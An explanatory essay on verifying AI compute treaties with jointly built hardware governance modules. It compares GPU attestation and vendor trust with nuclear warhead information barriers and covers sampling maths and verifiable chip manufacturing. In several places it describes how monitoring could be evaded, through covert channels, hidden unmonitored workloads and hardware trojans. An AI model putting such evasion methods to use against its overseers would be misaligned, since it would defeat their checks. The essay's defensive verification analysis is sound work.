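# Jointly Built External Governance Modules for AI Hardware as an Alternative to Trusting Chip Vendors

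## Why the chip vendor has to be trusted, and what a separate module would change

AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Building a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for months, and only a few companies can make them. Many proposals for regulating AI, by domestic law or by treaty, therefore attach their rules to the chips. A rule might cap the computation used for a single model, or forbid wide release before certain safety tests. Someone then has to check that the chips' owners comply.

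Accelerators already contain security features that could do part of this checking, but anyone who relies on them must trust the company that made the chip. The alternative is a governance module, a separate device that records, checks or limits how the owner uses the accelerator. Rival parties could design, build, inspect and seal such a module together.

### How an accelerator identifies itself

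The best-documented case is NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU on the market with "confidential computing", a mode that prevents the owner of a rented machine from reading or altering the code a customer runs on it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) gives the company's account of the mechanism. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) presents a reconstruction of it from the outside, done at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

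It begins in the factory. NVIDIA burns a secret number, the private key, into tiny fuses in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature that the private key has made, and nobody without the private key can forge one. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. A buyer cannot watch this happen, and must also believe that NVIDIA never certifies a key that sits in no chip at all. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains why that matters: whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports about software that never ran, without even possessing the chip. (TEEs, trusted execution environments, are the isolated regions in which confidential computing takes place.)

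The next link is firmware, the low-level software inside the chip. NVIDIA writes and signs all of it. The signature shows that the code came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what the code does. Most of the code is closed, so the buyer has to believe that NVIDIA has put nothing hostile into it and has never signed a special version for a particular customer.

When the power comes on, the chip checks these signatures in sequence, a procedure called secure boot. Code in read-only memory checks the firmware of a small security processor. That processor checks the first piece of code for the GPU's control processor, which then loads and checks the rest. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip adds its own check at the start. Nothing checks the first component in the chain, called the root of trust, and every later check depends on it. The buyer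 must trust that this component's silicon matches its description and contains no hardware trojan (a malicious circuit).

The last step is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. The customer's software sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing that number and 64 records with fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Including the number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The customer's software then follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any have been revoked, and fetches the expected fingerprints from another NVIDIA server.

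So NVIDIA supplies the chip's identity, the list of revoked identities and the reference measurements that the chip's firmware is checked against. A match shows that the chip runs the firmware NVIDIA intended. The chip would still match if that firmware miscounted operations or stopped counting on a secret command.

Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's H100 from the outside, using an eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and its patents. Among other tests, they read every address in the window through which a host computer reaches the chip's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA publishes no specification that would explain them all. This is not evidence of a back door, but it shows that a well-equipped industrial laboratory cannot rule one out from the outside.

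Two further gaps would remain even with an honest vendor. NVIDIA designed the mode to protect a customer from the machine's operator, and Nertney puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope, but under a treaty the operator may be a state with its own chip laboratories. Attestation also covers only one software environment at a time. As Gloria Z notes, the operator could run a monitored environment for the inspectors and a second, unmonitored one on the same machine. By her rough figures, a hidden 1% of capacity in a data centre of 10,000 GPUs would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she was a fellow.

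A rival state may refuse to depend on the vendor because the other side's government could secretly order the vendor to certify false keys or sign altered firmware. Chinese officials already suspect that NVIDIA's chips contain off-switches.

Switching suppliers only changes which side has to trust the other's vendor. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, also relies on a key that the vendor embeds during manufacture and on firmware that the vendor signs. Attestation by a second company helps a little. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 GPUs, singly or in groups, but Intel is also American, and the GPUs' certificates still trace back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's confidential computing features have improved. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, whereas *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell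 GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between GPUs, though the chain of attestation still ends at the manufacturer.

### Moving the check out of the chip

The prover owns the hardware and claims to follow the rules, and the verifier checks those claims. In an agreement between two states, each state would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

A governance module can be a processor beside the accelerator, a box on the network cable, or a sealed enclosure around a whole server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) described an early version, a secure processor that could save snapshots of an accelerator's memory or control which other chips the accelerator communicates with. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. A separate module can be easier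 to trust because the chip vendor doesn't have to make it, and the prover and verifier can both vet a purpose-built device before relying on it. Neither can change the design of an accelerator already on sale. A device on the network cable also observes the actual traffic, regardless of what the accelerator's firmware reports.

Each side has reason to fear the module. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) address both fears with two requirements for a network gateway. The prover must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the verifier must not be able to extract the prover's trade secrets through the device. They think two rivals would struggle to establish trust in one chip, though open designs and supply chains might make it possible, and they arrange the gateway so that the two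 sides never have to trust the same processor.

There is a serious argument for staying with the vendor's features, which already exist. Gloria Z points out that companies selling private AI services have a commercial motive to make these features more trustworthy, while treaty equipment has no comparable market. She also warns that giving an auditor access to a vendor's factory only moves the need for trust to the auditor. The same applies to modules, because a jointly built device shifts trust from the vendor to the parties' procedure for inspecting it. This is an improvement only if each side can send its own inspectors and believe what they find.

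### Fingerprints, seals and the cheat who fears detection

Most module designs depend on hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint that a public formula computes from data of any size. Its length is fixed, at 48 bytes for SHA-384, the formula NVIDIA uses for firmware. Changing one character of the data changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its hash, or to find other data with the same hash.

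This allows a commitment, which binds a party to data without revealing it. The prover hands over the hash today and keeps the data. Months later the verifier picks a record and demands the original, which goes to a closed facility that recomputes the hash and replays the computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. If the prover has altered the record, the hashes differ. (Where the data would be easy to guess, the prover mixes in a random number first, so that nobody can find them by trial and error.)

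The verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges detect a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however much traffic the data centre handles. The formula does not cover data that bypassed the device and left no hash.

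Covert channels, hidden paths by which information leaves a system, are therefore a concern. Some use physical properties, such as the timing of network packets or the polarisation of light in a fibre, that an observer recording only the ordinary signal would miss. Others hide messages in the data itself, for instance in the padding bytes that bring a short packet up to its minimum length. A prover could use such a channel to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, and a verifier could use one to smuggle out secrets in the module's reports.

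Physical interference calls for a separate defence. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference, such as a broken seal, that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive device detects interference and acts at once, for example by erasing its keys. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. He reasons that a state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but could hardly do so to thousands of chips. He thinks the larger danger from a state is a back door added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

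These measures detect cheating only some of the time, a situation cryptographers have modeled. They had usually assumed either a semi-honest adversary, who follows the rules but tries to learn too much, or a malicious one, who will do anything. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a type between the two, the covert adversary, who cheats only when it expects to escape detection. A protocol designed for covert adversaries has to catch cheating with a fixed probability, called the "deterrence factor".

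Let ε be the probability that a cheater is caught, *c* the penalty for being caught, and *g* the gain from cheating. The cheater keeps the gain either way, since a state that has secretly trained a model still has it after being exposed. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once ε × *c* > *g*. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) suggests that catching one attempt in ten may be secure enough, but the penalty would then have to exceed ten times the gain. If 96% of attempts were caught, the penalty would need to be only about 4% larger than the gain. Better sampling cannot deter cheating if *c* is no larger than *g*. A government that expects a secret model to decide a war may consider no available penalty large enough.

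The penalty for cheating also depends on whether others believe the accusation. In the original model, the honest party could catch a cheat without being able to prove it. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes how Asharov and Orlandi added a proof that any third party can check. A treaty would need something similar, since much of the penalty would come from other governments.

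### Where modules fit among the proposals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They call these methods layers because each could in principle verify compliance on its own, and together they would compensate for one another's failures.

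| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs and attestations from the accelerator | Untrusted suppliers; unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | External devices that copy data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power draw, set against declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
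| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties cannot easily verify the findings |

Governance modules belong mainly to the rows for taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and that external devices could be the best way to make existing accelerators verifiable. They expect a determined state to get round both until research has advanced much further. Their ranking is an informed judgement based on published literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, and most of the devices are untested.

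Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement and grades their readiness. He classes FlexHEG, a design that puts a checking chip beside the accelerator, as requiring research and development, meaning that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. He rates on-site inspection as deployable now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, instead classify the ways an agreement could fail: monitored chips might break the rules, new chips might escape monitoring, or existing chips might stay hidden. They list external verification devices as a response only to the first, and find them in four of the eight treaty proposals they compare. They expect the search for hidden chips to break down first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. A module does not help find hidden chips, since it can govern only the accelerators it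 is attached to.

According to published work up to mid-2026, nobody has deployed a jointly built governance module in an AI data centre. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues presented their gateway as a specification at a conference that summer, and estimated that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

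The designs differ greatly in how much equipment they would need. Cankaya and colleagues want their gateway to serve clusters on the order of 100,000 accelerators. At eight accelerators per server, as in the server that Gu and colleagues tested, a cluster of 100,000 would fill 12,500 servers. It would need up to 100,000 checking chips if these sat beside the accelerators, or 12,500 sealed server enclosures. It might need only one gateway per pod, a group of server racks that work together as one unit and may hold thousands of chips. The margin for error is small at this scale. At the speed per chip that Gloria Z assumes, a hidden 1% of the cluster would perform 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days.

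## Nuclear warhead inspection and measuring devices built for two distrustful sides

Nuclear laboratories have worked since the late 1980s on a device with much the same purpose as a governance module. If two states agreed to dismantle part of their arsenals, each would send inspectors to confirm that the other's sealed containers held warheads or plutonium from warheads. Radiation passes through the container wall, so a detector outside can show what is inside. But a full measurement would also reveal how much nuclear material the weapon contains and how its designers arranged it, which no nuclear state will show a foreigner. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a legal obstacle too, since it forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others build such weapons.

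The inspectors therefore cannot see the raw measurement, and they have no reason to accept the owner's summary of it. Alexander Glaser, who works on disarmament at Princeton University, describes one such case in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States were shown a green light on a radiation detector, which was meant to confirm that hidden weapon components were real. One of them said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED with a battery.

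An inspection device has to pass two checks, which Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, call certification and authentication. In certification, the host (the weapon's owner, and so the prover) makes sure that the device can't leak secrets. In authentication, the inspectors (the verifier) make sure that the device's light depends on a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to control it. The two checks conflict because inspectors would like to take the device apart after using it, but by then it may contain the host's secrets. Kütt and Glaser knew of no device that had satisfied both sides, despite about thirty years of research.

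### How an information barrier works

Laboratories developed the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only the kind of answer agreed in advance. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes the plutonium version built at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory.

The host puts the closed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors count the gamma rays and neutrons that come out. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the number of rays counted at each energy gives the proportions of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The neutron counts help determine the mass. A computer inside the enclosure calculates these values, which are secret, and compares each one with a non-secret threshold that both sides agreed on beforehand. Only the result passes to the panel outside, which shows a green light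 if the item is consistent with the declaration and a red light if it isn't.

MacArthur wants each part of the barrier to be as simple as possible, with several layers of protection so that no single failure can release a secret. The device should also collect as little secret data as it can, because any data left in its memory after a measurement would give the host a reason to keep the inspectors away from it. The design contains no secrets, so both sides can study every drawing.

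He also proposes an open mode for items that are not secret, in which the inspectors can watch all the data on a screen and check that the lights agree with it. A dishonest host could still build a device that measures correctly in open mode and cheats in closed mode, so the measuring part must work independently of the mode.

Checking an item against thresholds like these is called the attribute approach. Its weakness is that a large enough piece of weapons-grade plutonium passes whether or not it came from a warhead. The template approach compares the item's spectrum with that of a reference item, such as a warhead taken at random from its missile while inspectors watch. It works in a few minutes with a cheap, low-resolution detector, while attribute measurements can take hours. However, the device has to store the reference spectrum, which is secret.

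### The Trilateral Initiative and a Russian machine paid for by the United States

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to develop information barriers into treaty equipment. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, gives its history in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The two powers would place plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in secret shapes. The experts first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up any secrets, but they found none and settled on barriers. Inspectors would confirm only that a container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass, not that it came from a warhead.

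American experts demonstrated one such system to a Russian delegation in August 2001, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*. This may be the visit in Glaser's story. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built a second system, the AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays). The United States paid for it, and all three parties took part in the initial design.

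The AVNG contained two computers, which Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, describe. One ran the measurement and treated every item identically. The other read the sensors that showed whether the container was marked as secret, and controlled what appeared outside. Data could pass from the measuring computer to the controlling computer but never back, so the measurement could not depend on the mode. (Where the hardware itself enforces the direction, engineers call such a link a data diode.)

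VNIIEF demonstrated the machine in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the American observers sat in a conference room with a telephone link to the secure area where the machine stood. Each afternoon they watched a film of the morning's work. To check that the film was new, they handed over an unpredictable object every day, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared on camera. They also telephoned at times they chose and asked the operators to wave.

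The Russians measured three plutonium sources of certified composition, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Three lights on the machine showed whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass was above 2 kilograms. The lights were correct every time. The operators then tested the machine's defences by opening a door during a closed-mode run, pressing the emergency stop and cutting the power. Each time, the computers shut the system down as designed.

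This is good evidence that the machine could measure plutonium, but weaker evidence that it could not be rigged. Kondratov and colleagues describe only one measurement in closed mode, and list none of the fourth certified source, whose mass and isotope ratio were exactly at the two thresholds. The baggage tags showed when the operators had made the film, but the film could not show what the electronics were doing. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication does not usually give absolute confidence, so they combine many partial measures: joint design, reference sources with seals, modular construction and a random choice of what to measure.

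Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, drew lessons for any joint project between adversaries. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but he wished they had talked more. He thought the work succeeded because the problem was narrow, with three fixed questions about plutonium and an early agreement that the answers needed an information barrier. He assumed that the host would always supply the equipment, even after joint design, because the host's safety and security rules apply inside its buildings. He thought the project took much too long, partly because of staff turnover, budgets and policymakers. The experts had published technical requirements by 2001, eight years before the demonstration.

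By 2009 there was no agreement under which the machine could be used. The United States and Russia had come close to a model agreement in November 2001, but neither the Bush nor the Putin administration supported the project as its predecessor had. Shea later said that the new governments decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In its final report in 2002, the joint working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the inspections. But Shea later listed the authentication of instruments among the issues the project had left unresolved, according to a summary of his talk in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*. The Initiative ended for political reasons, but inspectors would have had the same doubt about the green light at its first real inspection.

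### A barrier designed by Britain and Norway

Norway has no nuclear weapons, so its partnership with Britain, which began in 2007, had to avoid revealing any design secrets from the start. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a light, battery-powered information barrier that the two countries designed together from standard electronic parts. The device was designed only to determine whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample exceeded an agreed threshold. The team tested it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards.

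The two countries wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version used Ada, a fairly readable language, but a compiler must translate it into the device's own instructions, so the inspectors have to trust the compiler too. The other version used assembly code, which is harder to read but corresponds closely to what the processor does.

They called the result a research tool and warned that using it in a working facility would be difficult. One reason had emerged in a 2010 exercise, when Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that stood in for a warhead store. For security reasons, the hosts did not give them plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fake the radiation measurement from outside the device, and left without a suitable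 inspection plan. Even a perfect instrument would not have solved this, because the inspectors could not rely on its readings without knowing enough about the room around it.

### Why Princeton went back to a chip from the 1970s

The Princeton group tried to make the device cheap and simple enough for outsiders to examine. Its first prototype, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), followed the template approach and used a Red Pitaya, a small ready-made computer board. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, put its total cost at 700 dollars. They used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item. For the fake, they placed a weak caesium-137 source beside it, which raised the count rate by about 7%. The software measured the largest gap between the cumulative spectra of the item and the template. Over 50 one-minute measurements of each, the gap averaged 0.004 for the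 genuine item and 0.016 for the fake, and a limit of 0.010 separated them reliably.

But the IBX ran Linux, and parts of the Red Pitaya's design were not public, so nobody outside the manufacturer could check the whole board. Kütt and Glaser found that most earlier barriers also used commercial operating systems or closed components, even though their builders had praised simplicity. The table draws on their comparison. TRIS is a template device from Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, and AMS/IB is the American system of 2001.

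| Device | Built by | Processor | Software base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | United States | Intel 386SX and 486DX, in five computers | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| TRIS | Sandia | 586-class | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway barrier | Britain and Norway | 8-bit ATmega 2560, 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Princeton | 32-bit Xilinx Zynq, 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | Princeton | 8-bit MOS 6502, 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in code |

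For their second prototype, the IBX II, Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Kütt and Glaser trusted it because a chip this weak has very little spare capacity in which to hide a working back door, and because nobody in the 1970s could have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a large working copy from separate transistors, so an inspector can compare a suspect chip with these.

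The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two extra cards. One supplies high voltage to a standard sodium-iodide detector, in which each gamma ray causes a flash of light and then an electrical pulse. The other measures the height of each pulse, which depends on the ray's energy, and the 6502 adds it to a running count. After 262,144 pulses, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, the program sorts the spectrum into twelve broad energy bins. It then compares the count *M* in each bin with the template's count *T*:

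χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*, summed over the twelve bins.

The formula squares each difference, so a real difference in any bin adds much more to this sum than small random ones do. Kütt and Glaser again used cobalt as the genuine item and cobalt with a little caesium as the fake, and measured each 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate, with a provisional limit of 100 between them. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern commercial system. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an inspector to read line by line.

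Glaser said of such chips that "it basically would be impossible to build in a backdoor". His claim covers only the processor, and the rest of the machine needs the same scrutiny, including the high-voltage supply, which is a commercial module, and the separate chip that converts the pulses into numbers. A chip's age is also hard to prove, because a company still makes the 6502 and a cheat could put a modern chip into an old package. Kütt and Glaser therefore proposed checking samples with X-ray microscopes or finding evidence of when a chip was made. The experiment used weak laboratory sources. A similar detector measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball in 2017, and Glaser et al. note in *Science & Global Security* that the twelve numbers in such a template would count as highly sensitive if they came from a warhead, so even the simplest barrier has to protect them.

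### Comparing warheads without recording them

An approach from cryptography avoids storing these numbers in a computer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applied the idea to physical objects, and its calculations suggest that inspectors could detect missing material while learning nothing about the warhead's design.

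Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe the procedure in slides. The host has a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and a second item to test. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads two sets of bubble detectors, which record neutrons as visible bubbles, with a "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image, so that places where more neutrons would get through start with fewer bubbles. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which item, and a neutron source then shines through both. If the items are the same, the old and new bubbles add up to the same total in every detector (5,000 in the simulations), and the image is blank apart from random noise.

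A cheating host could load one set with the negative of a fake. But the inspector has an even chance of putting that set behind the real warhead, which would make an image appear. The chance of catching the fake after *k* rounds is 1 − (1/2)^*k*, which is 50% for one round and more than 95% for five. The host still handles the secret negative, but no electronics have to process it, and a successful test leaves nothing to read.

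In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues published an experiment that compared real objects this way, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The method greatly reduces the problem of trusting computers, but inspectors must still obtain a genuine reference warhead. Governments have not adopted it. According to APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, little progress followed the 2014 publication, and little was needed, because nobody was negotiating a treaty that would use the method.

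### What governments did adopt

Rivals have approved simpler equipment. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. The detectors needed no information barrier because such objects should give off no unusual radiation. When Sandia built a new set of this equipment, Russian specialists examined it for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia made fewer than 24 sets. Allies have gone further with information barriers. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2017) describes one that Livermore built for an American-British exercise in 2011 and that the two countries tested again in 2013 and 2014.

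These cases suggest that approval is fairly easy when the measurement contains no secrets or the parties already trust each other, but neither condition holds in the AI case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An inspector checking a warhead has to answer one question about one object, which doesn't change during the measurement. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes a much larger task. If a treaty banned certain uses of an approved model, the verifier would need evidence identifying every forward pass (each run of data through the model). Even with sparse sampling, Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, under rules that may change after installation.

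Vintage chips are too slow to process network traffic in AI data centres. The 6502 in the IBX II runs at one million clock cycles a second, while a single 400-gigabit network link of the kind these data centres use carries 50 billion bytes a second. To keep up, the chip would have to process 50,000 bytes in every cycle, but it handles data one byte at a time.

Changing rules create another problem. The AVNG's designers had three fixed questions to answer, and Luke doubted that adversaries could jointly design a general measuring system at all. A programmable checker can follow new rules, but both sides have to examine new software after every update. Glaser blamed the failure of earlier barriers on people adding features in this way until nobody fully understood the device.

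Radiation counts vary from one measurement to the next, so parties inspecting a warhead must negotiate a tolerance. Digital data avoid this problem because a file, unlike a warhead, can be hashed and checked for an exact match. Cankaya therefore separates recording from judging. The device that takes the fingerprints can stay simple, while the closed facility that examines samples later can run slower and more complicated software.

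A single green light from a warhead inspection reveals almost nothing about the warhead, but a module attached to a working data centre would report continually for years. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and that an adversary could store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. The same cluster may also serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies. The article calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable, whereas a state that expects a lasting lead in AI has less reason to accept any check.

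Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An inspector who gets a red light on one container can ask to measure it again, but with a million checks, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false accusations a day. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from a stray cosmic ray as well as from cheating, and that real violations could go unnoticed among the errors.

Small violations also matter more for AI hardware than for plutonium. The Trilateral experts assumed that diverting about 1% of the monitored plutonium could be strategically important, and used that figure to decide how many containers to sample. A hidden stock of plutonium stays the same size, but a hidden 1% of a large AI cluster keeps computing, so its total computation grows until it passes the treaty's limit.

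Several of the nuclear designers' methods would still work for AI modules. Inspectors could test a module with harmless traffic whose correct fingerprint they already knew, as the Americans did with certified plutonium. Links that carry data only one way would help keep secrets from leaking. The 2010 exercise is a reason to inspect the building as carefully as the device.

Kütt and Glaser had hoped that one chip, if it was simple enough, could satisfy both sides. Simplicity remains useful, but for a smaller part of the system. Cankaya wants the parts on which security depends to be as small as possible and separate from the fast processors that do the heavy computing. Rivals would not share even those parts, since each side treats any processor it did not make at home as untrusted, even after inspecting it.

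## Making a module's chips so that rivals can check them

Two rivals who wanted to rely on the same chip would have to check its design, the factory that made it and the finished chips. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues survey how an attacker could sabotage a chip at each stage from design to manufacture, and review the existing countermeasures to those attacks. They conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most damage. The chips in a governance module would surely belong in that group, because a treaty might depend on them.

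### From the drawing to the finished chip

Engineers describe a chip in a language that resembles computer code. Software turns this description into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Most design companies don't own an advanced factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry prepares a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build the chip's layers on a silicon wafer. Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips and seal each one in a package.

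According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a chip designer depends on others to transfer the files securely, protect the masks and wafers in transit, and follow the layout and process steps exactly. A single semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, according to a 2020 article in ACM Queue.

A hardware trojan, or malicious alteration, might make a governance module's chip skip a record when it receives a secret signal, or leak the data passing through it. Ilhan and colleagues consider attacks such as hostile circuit blocks from outside suppliers, substitution of the chip during packaging, and changes during fabrication that can be almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues point out that an update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

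Research on hardware trojans often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest foundry. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) considers the harder case in which several parties work together. A treaty has to allow for a still harder case, in which a government can give orders to all its companies. A test by one country's laboratory would then not reassure the other side about that country's foundry. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities and ways for chip companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets, though the rivals would still have to agree on who counts as neutral.

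### Checking the design

If the design is public, both sides can read it, and neither has to accept the other's account of what the chip does. They also need reproducible tools, software that always produces the same layout from the same description. Each side can then run its own copy, and the two can compare hashes of their layouts. If the hashes match, neither side's computers alone added an extra circuit. But a hostile program could add the same hidden circuit to both layouts, so both sides also need to be able to inspect the tools.

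Engineers can also formally verify a small circuit, which means proving mathematically that it gives the correct output for every possible input. Cankaya thinks that only formally verified logic can resist every kind of software attack, and that only very small designs are suitable for formal verification.

An open design can help attackers because they no longer have to work out how the chip functions. This matters less for a chip that rivals design together, because the most dangerous attacker is one of those rivals and already has the design.

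An open design doesn't show that the factory followed it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this among the things that the user of a secure chip has to trust. Some engineers have tried to limit what a foundry can do by having one foundry make the transistors and another add the wiring. This method relies on the first foundry not knowing the complete circuit, but researchers have found ways to infer the missing wiring, and a jointly published design would reveal it anyway.

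### Choosing chips at random and taking them apart

For the chip in FlexHEG, their own design, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the parties supervise the factory together. The production equipment would be locked to one approved design, and the parties would pick finished chips at random and image them completely under a microscope. An attacker would have to get past the supervisors and the lock, and then avoid detection in the imaging.

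To image a chip, a laboratory grinds or etches it away layer by layer and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the layout. Some differences are expected, because foundries add filler shapes that the designer didn't draw, but examiners have to account for every difference. They can also reconstruct the chip's wiring from the photographs and check that the circuit implements the design.

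This destroys the chip, so the parties can only examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The side that did not make the chips should choose the sample. For a large batch, the sampling formula for false records carries over, with *f* for the fraction of altered chips, *n* for the number examined and *d* for the chance that the laboratory recognises an altered one:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*.

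If 1% of the chips are altered and the laboratory always recognises them, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. If it recognises only one altered chip in ten, the parties need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The formula overstates the chance of discovery because it treats each examination as an independent attempt. An alteration that the microscope can't see in one chip will probably be invisible in all of them. In that case *d*, the chance of recognising an altered chip, is zero and no sample is large enough, which is one reason why imaging alone is not sufficient.

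Sampling also works badly when the parties need only a few devices. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with 4,000 in each pod would need 25 gateways. If one of the 25 contained an altered chip, examining five would find it only 20% of the time. The parties could reduce this problem by making many more chips than they need. Suppose they make 500, install 25 chosen at random and destroy another 100 to examine them. An attacker who wants an even chance of getting at least one altered chip installed would have to alter about 14, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one of those would be among the 100 examined. The extra chips would be a minor expense if they are small and cheap.

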